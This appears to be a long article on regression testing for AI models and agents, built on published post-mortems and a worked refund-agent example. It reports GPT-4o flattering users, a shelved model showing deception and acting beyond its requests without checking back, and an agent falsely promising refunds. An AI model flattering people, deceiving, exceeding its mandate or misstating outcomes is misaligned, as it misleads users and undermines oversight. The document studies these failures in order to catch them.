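On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

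The fault came from training. OpenAI trains the model by scoring its replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

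OpenAI also tested the combined model in four ways before release. The offline tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from hands-on testing, in which some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

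The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the A/B test may have shown only that the training had worked. Users of the new version were also more likely to come back each day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it would not have helped determine whether the model was flattering them.

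A direct test of sycophancy can be small. For example, a tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the model's verdicts. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI then chose the good measurements over the testers' unease and released the update. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

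The testers were right, but neither account gives a count of how often they had felt the same unease about an update that turned out fine. Without that count, nobody can tell how much weight such a warning deserves. The developer could find out by recording every objection its testers raise and what happens afterward.

Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

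The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic to some degree, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic. If so, comparing the April version only with the March one would have understated the problem, which is a reason to keep results from older versions too.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, OpenAI says it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process, commits to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and plans early trials with volunteers for some updates. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm,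 in which an adversarial user responds to what the model writes.

### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

The model itself didn't change in the next incident. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and offers it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the serving code and its configuration that overlapped in time:

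| Fault | Began (2025) | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix began on September 4; it reached Anthropic's own service and Google's by September 16, and Amazon's later |
| Servers produced corrupted text | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet |
| Servers lost the most probable token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from September 4 |

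The misrouted requests went to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server.

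The corrupted text came from a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. In an early status notice quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer, Anthropic said the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and ended on August 28. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for another five days.

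In December 2024, Anthropic found that its servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, and this search returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools changed the behaviour. A test for dropped tokens at many batch sizes would have been more likely to expose the second bug than a test of the supposed cause.

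Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety tests and performance checks, has engineers try the model, and deploys it to a small canary group. None of this stopped the three faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Users noticed, but their first complaints, in early August, looked like the normal variation in feedback. By late August, complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. They jumped on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as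 feedback.

Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters when it deploys new code. It has replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which was no longer much slower. It has also written tests that better distinguish a working server from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

### How an average hides a misrouted request

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted replies were, so suppose that a normal server passes 90% of trials and a wrong server passes 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points. The formula for separate samples gives the number of trials needed to detect that fall with 80% power:

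| Where the trials go | Share misrouted | Fall in the pass rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | About 555,000 |
| All servers, worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | About 1,570 |
| Only the affected servers | 100% | 20 points | About 60 |

Even 555,000 trials would help only if they went through the same router as customers' requests, because a suite that called a test server directly would never trigger the fault. The platform matters too, since the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's cloud service.

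A team that can't direct trials to particular servers can still record which server answered each one. Among 5,200 requests, about 41 would be misrouted. Comparing their pass rate with that of the rest gives about the same statistical power as comparing two averages of 555,000 trials each. This is slicing again, but by part of the system instead of kind of customer. The team has to set up the recording in advance, which takes very little effort, because it may be impossible to find out afterwards which server answered.

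The same users were misrouted repeatedly, which offers another way to find the fault. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 messages each, and 800 of the 100,000 messages go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server afresh for each message, most users would get at most one misrouted reply and have no reason to suspect a fault. If every user stayed on one server, eight users would get all 800. Their failure rate would rise from 10% to 30%, which would hardly ever happen by chance over 100 messages. The average over all messages is the same in both cases, but a team that also tracks results for each user could spot the eight.

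### Claude Code, March and April 2026

About six months later, Anthropic's coding product got worse without any fault in the servers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model:

| Change | Released (2026) | Reversed or fixed | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
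| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Passed code review, automated tests and staff use |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the product seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, so the tests did detect the loss, and the company judged it worth accepting. On Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users and pointed out that the product had shown a dialog announcing the change. One user replied that they had noticed only when the quality of the work collapsed, and had lost perhaps a day. Anthropic tried to make the setting more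 visible, but most users stayed on the default, and the company later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

Performance may have dropped more on the hardest tasks than on average. Anthropic doesn't break down its results by difficulty, so it's unclear whether this explains why users minded the drop more than the test results suggested.

The second change was meant to save time and money. When a session has been idle for over an hour, its whole history has to be processed again, so Anthropic decided to drop the model's older reasoning from the first request after the idle period. Because of a bug, the harness kept dropping it on every later turn. Claude continued working without the reasons for its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The missing reasoning also prevented the servers from reusing earlier processing. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached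 their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

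A context assertion like the shop's could have caught the bug, but only if the test had continued past the first request after the pause. That request is supposed to lack the old reasoning, so it looks the same with or without the bug. The test has to advance the clock by an hour, send several more messages, and check that the context still contains the reasoning from the first of them.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could also read the related code repositories, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6. The engineers already knew that this code contained a bug, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

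The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier tests had too few cases or the wrong kind. If they had too few, running more cases of the same kind would have revealed the drop. By the shop's figures, a paired test on 100 cases detects a 3-point fall only 21% of the time. If the earlier tests contained no tasks on which brevity does harm, repeating them would not have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the earlier suite as too narrow, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic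 makes.

The 3% figure is also uncertain. A team that removes many lines and runs many evaluations will see some drops by chance. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic gives no sample size or confidence interval.

As in 2025, users noticed the problems first. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but initially neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ, the developer Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. A team can measure such a shift from its logs without a grader, but a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a worse result.

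Other outside measurements were less consistent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the head of a security firm, who reported a 47% drop in code quality. She also cites tests by Veracode, which checks software for security flaws. In these tests, Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. The Veracode figures compare models and barely differ, so they are weak evidence of whether the product declined in March.

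Anthropic said it would run a broad suite for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial, more tests and a gradual release. More staff will use the exact version that customers have. The continuous tests on production servers that Anthropic promised in 2025 would not have caught the idle-session bug unless they ran through the Claude Code harness and included an idle hour.

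### Four kinds of miss

The seven faults got past the tests in four ways. A missing measure means that no test scores the quality that got worse. A missing condition means that the tests never create the circumstances in which the fault occurs. A diluted effect means that the fault appears too rarely in the tests to move the average. An overruled signal means that the team released the change despite a warning.

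| Fault | Kind of miss | What could have shown or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Missing measure and overruled signal | A sycophancy test that could block the release |
| Misrouted requests | Diluted effect | Results for each type of server |
| Corrupted text | Missing measure | Code that looks for unexpected characters |
| Lost tokens | Missing condition | Tests at many batch sizes on production hardware |
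| Lower reasoning effort | Overruled signal | A trial with some users before changing everyone's default |
| Discarded reasoning | Missing condition | Several messages after an idle hour, on the public build |
| Limits on length | Missing measure or diluted effect | The broader evaluations, run before release |

Some of these labels are debatable. The corrupted text was also rare, so it would have had little effect on the score of a general quality test. In the reasoning effort case, Anthropic misjudged what users wanted when weighing a small measured loss against a real benefit, more than it ignored a warning.

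The labels are useful because each kind of miss needs a different fix. Running more trials helps only with dilution, and even then a test aimed at the fault is usually far cheaper. Of the seven faults, only the misrouted requests and possibly the length limits were missed because of dilution, so enlarging the suite after every escaped regression would have been a poor use of money in most of these cases.

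A missing measure is the hardest gap to fix in advance, because a team has to think of the measure first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's replies 175% more often than before, and no evaluation flagged it. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits.

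The habit of mentioning goblins was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI found that the reward used to train this personality had favoured replies with creature words, and that the habit had spread to replies that didn't use the personality. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone knew the cause, and it had the habit too.

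The shop could look for surprises like this, without anyone having to think of goblins beforehand, by replaying the same conversations through its old and new agents and listing the words whose frequency changed most. The list would also include Thai characters that appeared in English replies, but it wouldn't help detect flattery written in ordinary words.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

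The companies that made the mistakes wrote these post-mortems, and most of the data is available only to them, so outsiders can't check the 0.8% or 3% figures. Where journalists have interviewed employees, as with GPT-4o, the resulting account is less flattering than the company's, although some of those employees were anonymous and may have had their own reasons to talk.

Motives are even harder to check. Nolan reports speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic acknowledged that computing power was limited but said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that its post-mortem documented the causes in full. Lower effort and less stored reasoning would both save computing power as well as time, so the published facts are consistent with either explanation.

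An investigation can also miss a cause. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found smaller faults and some shifts in behaviour over time, but no single large fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), written by a user in January, traced a regression to security code that had first shipped on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. That code ran at start-up in the release builds that users install, so developers using other builds may not have seen the problem.

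Post-mortems can't show how often a suite succeeds, because companies seldom publish the regressions they catch. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models, which makes this a regression that the tests caught. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

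A team can learn from published post-mortems what kinds of gaps to look for in its own test suite, but not how likely that suite is to catch the next regression. If one company's tests catch 95 of every 100 regressions and another's catch 50, their post-mortems on the worst regression each one missed could still look identical.

The post-mortems also cover only regressions that somebody noticed. All three incidents were discovered because many people were using the products closely and complained. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who points out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

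## Combining the results into a decision to ship

The layers of a suite seldom all agree, and somebody has to turn their results into a yes or a no.

### What teams report doing

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed agents. Their work received gifts from companies including Amazon, Google and IBM. LangChain, which sells evaluation software, ran a public survey in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Notion, which makes workplace software, surveyed AI engineers in mid-2026 with the investor Amplify Partners and the hosting company Vercel. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a survey that the news site VentureBeat ran in August among its own readers and panel members.

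| Source | Who answered | Fixed test cases | Live measurement | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | 20 teams | 25% have a set | 75% rely on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead | Every team with an LLM judge also has people review outputs |
| Pan and colleagues, survey | 31 practitioners | | | 74% have people check outputs |
| LangChain | 1,340 people | 52% | 37% | 60% use human review |
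| Notion | 1,053 people | | 56% monitor quality closely | 73% have people approve agents' actions |
| Plumb | 140 people | | | 42% of those with autonomous agents expect to keep human approval of changes |

The last column mixes different jobs. People may grade an agent's output, approve a single action such as a refund, or approve a new version of the agent, and a team that does one of these may not do the others.

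None of the surveys used a random sample. The 74% comes from only 31 answers, so even a random sample of that size would give an interval from 57% to 86%. Still, none of the surveys is evidence that a full suite is normal. Among LangChain's respondents with agents in live use, 23% did no evaluation. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the Notion survey, reports that the most common method is still "vibe" review, in which people try the product and judge it by feel.

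In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test before release said that an AI feature had passed those tests and then failed a customer in the past year. Even a low failure rate per release can produce a figure that high. A company that released a change every week, each with a 2% chance of causing such a failure, would have a 65% chance of at least one in a year.

Anthropic describes how two of its customers built their suites. Descript, whose agent edits videos, tests whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. It began with manual grading, then moved to LLM judges that use criteria from the product team and are periodically checked against human grading. It now runs separate suites for quality and regressions. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started testing only after it had many users. Within three months it had a system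 that analyses the generated code, has other agents try out the apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to check whether the agent followed instructions. Bolt's example suggests that a team can recover from starting late, but Anthropic doesn't report how many regressions either suite caught or missed.

### Why many gates stop good changes

A gate is a rule that can stop a release. Suppose the shop sets up 20 gates, one for each slice, policy clause and quality score, and each wrongly stops 5% of harmless changes. If the gates err independently, a harmless change passes all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The gates stop the other 64%, and engineers soon learn to ignore them.

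The shop can retest each alarm on fresh cases and stop the change only if the gate fails again. A harmless change fails a given gate twice in a row 0.25% of the time, and fails at least one of the 20 gates twice about 5% of the time. Fresh cases matter because rerunning the old ones would repeat any bad luck in their selection. Retesting adds little work for a harmless change, since on average only one gate in 20 needs it.

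Requiring two detections reduces power. A gate that detects a certain regression 80% of the time will detect it in both runs only 64% of the time. Restoring 80% power takes about a third more cases in each test. The shop could instead run each gate once at the stricter 0.25% level, which gives the same protection against false alarms. With the original number of cases, however, each gate's power would fall to about 40%.

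Real gates often share transcripts or a judge, so their errors overlap and the true figure is probably below 64%. The shop can measure it by repeatedly sending its current version through the suite as if it were new and counting how often at least one gate stops it.

A non-inferiority test clears a change only if the data rule out a drop larger than the margin. The more of these tests a change must pass, the more likely a harmless change is to be blocked. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 33% chance of passing five independent ones. The shop should therefore use these tests only for a few broad measures, and give each one enough cases that a harmless change is likely to pass.

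A team might save money by running only part of each test set. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates the full score of one organisation's agent from a partial run and past results on each question. The study measured how closely the estimated scores and rankings matched those from the full run, so it doesn't establish whether a partial run would catch a regression.

### What should block a release

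Most measures shouldn't block a release. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, some checks decide whether the agent passes, while the test only records others, such as token use and response time. The number of turns is in both groups. A conversation fails if it takes more than ten turns, but a rise from six to eight is only for the team to note.

A measure should block a release if a bad result on it would make the team hold back an otherwise good change. In the shop, forbidden refunds and wrongful refusals meet that standard, but a slightly less friendly tone doesn't. In the Notion survey, only 15% of respondents put safety or policy among the things they monitor most closely, compared with 48% for cost. A shop with those priorities would notice a rise in its token bill sooner than a rise in forbidden refunds.

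A team can block a change without rejecting it for good. In the scheme that Chishti and colleagues propose, the team reviews an update that misses a threshold and may adapt the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, then tests again.

Somebody also has to read the watched measures, and the verdict depends partly on what that person is shown. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software engineering students judged whether updates to an agent had preserved particular behaviours. When they saw only the edit, they took a median of 95 seconds per case, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.34. When they also saw a set of generated tests with the results, the median fell to 61 seconds and agreement rose to 0.61. Raw transcripts helped less. A reviewer at the shop should therefore get the edit and the test results together, with transcripts available if needed.

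### An instruction to write shorter replies

Suppose the shop's agent writes replies of about 110 words, and customers keep asking about things it has already told them. An engineer adds "Keep replies under 60 words" to the system prompt. The numbers in this example are invented, except the 44 cents per simulated conversation, which is Ndzomga's median. Before running anything, the team writes down this plan.

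| Layer | Sample | Run time | Cost | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | 400 tests | 2 minutes | Almost nothing | Any failure |
| Graded cases | 600 cases, both versions | 30 minutes | $120 | A 3-point drop that the data can't rule out, or a confirmed drop in one of five slices |
| Regression set | 200 cases, about 1,200 trials | 30 minutes | $120 | Any case that the rule for flaky cases flags |
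| Simulated conversations | 150 scenarios, both versions | 2 hours | $132 | A 3-point drop that the data can't rule out |
| Replay | 2,000 openings, both versions | 1 hour | $400 | Any forbidden refund that a person confirms |
| First release | 5% of customers, about 117 refunds | 7 days | Staff time | The conditions for reversal below |
| A/B test | About 1,830 customers per version | 11 days | Staff time | A 3-point drop that the data can't rule out |

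The team starts with the evaluation layers that are cheapest to run and stops at the first real failure. The team also monitors response time, token use, messages per conversation and the share of conversations passed to staff.

One component test fails immediately because it compares the system prompt with a stored copy. The engineer updates the copy, and all 400 tests pass.

On the 600 graded cases, the old version passes 540 and the new one 546. The new version breaks 18 cases and repairs 24, so the average rises by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +3.1. That rules out a 3-point drop. But the slices disagree:

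| Slice | Cases | Old version passes | New version passes | Broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 | 100 | 92 | 84 | 10 | 2 |
| The other four slices | 500 | 448 | 462 | 8 | 22 |

If breaks and repairs were equally likely, a split of at least ten to two against the new version would occur about 2% of the time. But the team is checking five slices, and at the 5% level, 23% of harmless changes would trigger a false alarm in at least one of them. So the team runs both versions on 200 fresh cases with large refunds, for another $40. The old version passes 184 and the new one passes 170, breaking 19 cases and repairing 5. A split that bad would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. The second batch also gives a better estimate of the drop, about 7 points, because the team chose to retest this slice only after it had done badly in the first batch.

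The engineer reads the ten broken transcripts from the first batch. In all ten, the database is correct because the request went to a person and the agent paid nothing. But in eight of them, the agent had shortened "A colleague will decide whether to refund your $240" to "Your $240 refund is being processed."

If the only choice were between the two prompts, the old one should stay, even though the new one fixed more cases than it broke. Most of the fixes were replies that got to the point sooner, whereas a customer who wrongly believes that $240 is on its way may spend it. The plan also made a confirmed drop in a slice a reason to stop, and the team wrote that rule before it knew which slice would get worse.

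The shop can keep the gains and avoid the harm because they come from different replies. The engineer changes the harness so that after every handover it sends a fixed message saying that a colleague will decide. The model no longer writes that message, so a component test can check it.

When all the tests are run again, the repaired agent passes 552 of the 600 cases, a gain of 2 percentage points with an interval from −0.1 to +4.1. It passes 186 of the 200 additional cases, where the old version passed 184, and the interval excludes a drop of more than 2.4 points. Those cases are still a fair test because nobody read their transcripts while making the repair.

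In the regression set, ten cases fail at least once in five trials, which is the number expected by chance if each case normally passes 99% of the time. When each of the ten is run 20 more times, none fails three or more times. Replaying 2,000 openings produces no forbidden refunds, so the rate is probably below 0.15%. There could still be 15 forbidden refunds a month at that rate, so the refund tool has its own limits.

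### When a result stays inconclusive

The simulated conversations don't show whether the agent became better at conversations or noticeably worse. The new version fails 9 scenarios that the old one passed and passes 11 that the old one failed, which raises the total from 126 to 128 of 150. The interval for the change in pass rate runs from −4.5 to +7.2 points. The plan's 3-point rule was unrealistic for so few scenarios.

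At this rate of disagreement, a proper test would need about 1,160 scenarios. If each new scenario costs $2.50 to write and 88 cents to run on both versions, the extra thousand or so would cost about $3,400. That might be worth it for a new model, but it's a lot for a one-line prompt change.

It is cheaper to add cases like those on which the versions disagree. In four of the nine broken scenarios, the customer asked for two things in one message and the new version dealt with only the first. The team writes 100 new scenarios like these and runs them for $338. The old version passes 85 and the new one 83, and the interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +4.2 points. The interval is still wide, but only a tenth of the shop's conversations contain such messages, so even an 8-point drop would lower the overall pass rate by only 0.8 points.

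This tests the one explanation the transcripts suggested, but the results for the other 90% of conversations remain uncertain. The team shouldn't rerun only the 20 scenarios that changed and substitute the new results into the average, because a scenario that both versions happened to pass may also have become less reliable. As with an A/B test, the team should fix the number of extra cases in advance or use a sequential test.

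The team could also narrow the claim to what the 600 graded cases support, which is short replies to single requests. The harness could then add the new line only to the first reply in a conversation. The shop would get less of the benefit but would rely only on what it has tested.

Releasing to fewer users limits the harm, but a week at 5% of users covers only 117 refunds, far too few to measure a drop of 4.5 points. A limited release therefore makes sense only as a step towards a larger test.

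The remaining option is to accept the risk, which is reasonable if somebody states it and takes responsibility for it. The shop's note, signed by the head of support, might read: "Multi-turn conversations may have become up to 4.5 points worse. That would affect about five customers in the first week and about 80 in the A/B test. The head of support accepts this until the A/B test ends." The exception needs an end date because otherwise a temporary risk becomes permanent without anyone deciding to make it so.

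### The first release

For a week, 5% of customers get the new version. The on-call engineer will restore the old one, without asking anybody, if any of these things happens:

- The agent makes a refund that the policy forbids. Code compares every payment with its order.
- The agent shows a customer somebody else's details.
- Staff, who read all the transcripts, find two conversations with false promises.

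The current version makes a false promise in about 0.3% of conversations, so a new version with the same rate would trigger the last condition about 5% of the time. A version that made false promises in 4% of conversations would trigger it 95% of the time. Restoring the old prompt takes a few minutes, but staff would also have to write to every customer who had received a false promise.

They find one false promise and nothing else, so the A/B test begins. After 11 days, the new version of the agent has solved the problem for 91.0% of customers, and the old version for 90.1%. The interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to +2.8 points, which excludes a 3-point drop, so the shop releases the change to everyone.

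The number of messages customers send per conversation, one of the watched measures, rose from eight to nine, perhaps because the short replies leave something out. That wouldn't justify undoing the release, but it gives the engineer a reason to read what customers ask in the extra message.

### Heavy testing or quick reversal

Including two days for the offline tests and the repair, the shop has spent about $1,200 and almost three weeks on one line of its prompt. A team that releases several changes a week can't put every change through this process.

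One argument for releasing fast and reversing fast is that, if the new version really solves 0.9% more problems, each month of delay leaves about 90 more customers without a solution. Another is that offline tests cover only what the team thought of. Problems are also easier to diagnose in a small change that reaches users quickly than in a month of changes released together.

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed rely on live evidence, but they also limit what their agents can do. Some agents can only read data, some serve only employees, and others suggest actions that an expert has to approve. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. With these limits, a bad version mostly wastes an expert's time. Such limits may be becoming less common. In the Notion survey, the share of agent users whose agents can write data rose from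 52% to 90% in a year, and a quarter of agent users gave their agents full autonomy.

To reverse a release quickly, a team also needs a working earlier version to return to. In another VentureBeat survey, reported in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live application during the past year. Of those, 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs older models alongside new ones because upgrades break its workflows. Anthropic argues that teams with good suites can adopt a new model in days while others need weeks. Marshall's respondents often needed weeks, but the survey didn't cover how they tested, so we can't tell from it whether better suites would have helped.

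Fast release is unacceptable when a failure could do harm that reversing the release can't undo. Restoring the old prompt doesn't recover lost money or a deleted record, or make a customer's address private again after the agent has shown it to a stranger. A small release also may not reveal the problem. If a leak happens in one conversation in 1,000, or about ten times a month after a full release, a week at 5% of traffic would have only an 11% chance of showing it.

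The same applies where a failure could injure someone or break the law. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that an assistant in a clinical research system can breach the rules by giving even technically correct treatment advice if it is only supposed to answer questions about the software. A large enough change in such a product's behaviour may also require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, so a team can't release a change just to see what happens.

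How much testing a change needs should be judged by the worst thing it could cause with all the code limits in place, rather than by the number of lines changed. Even the shop's style edit altered what the agent promised. But because the refund tool enforces the $100 and 30-day limits, no prompt edit can cause a forbidden refund, and the shop can send most wording changes to a small release after an hour of tests. An edit to the refund tool's limits, the identity check or the code that retries payments needs the full process, even if it changes a single character.
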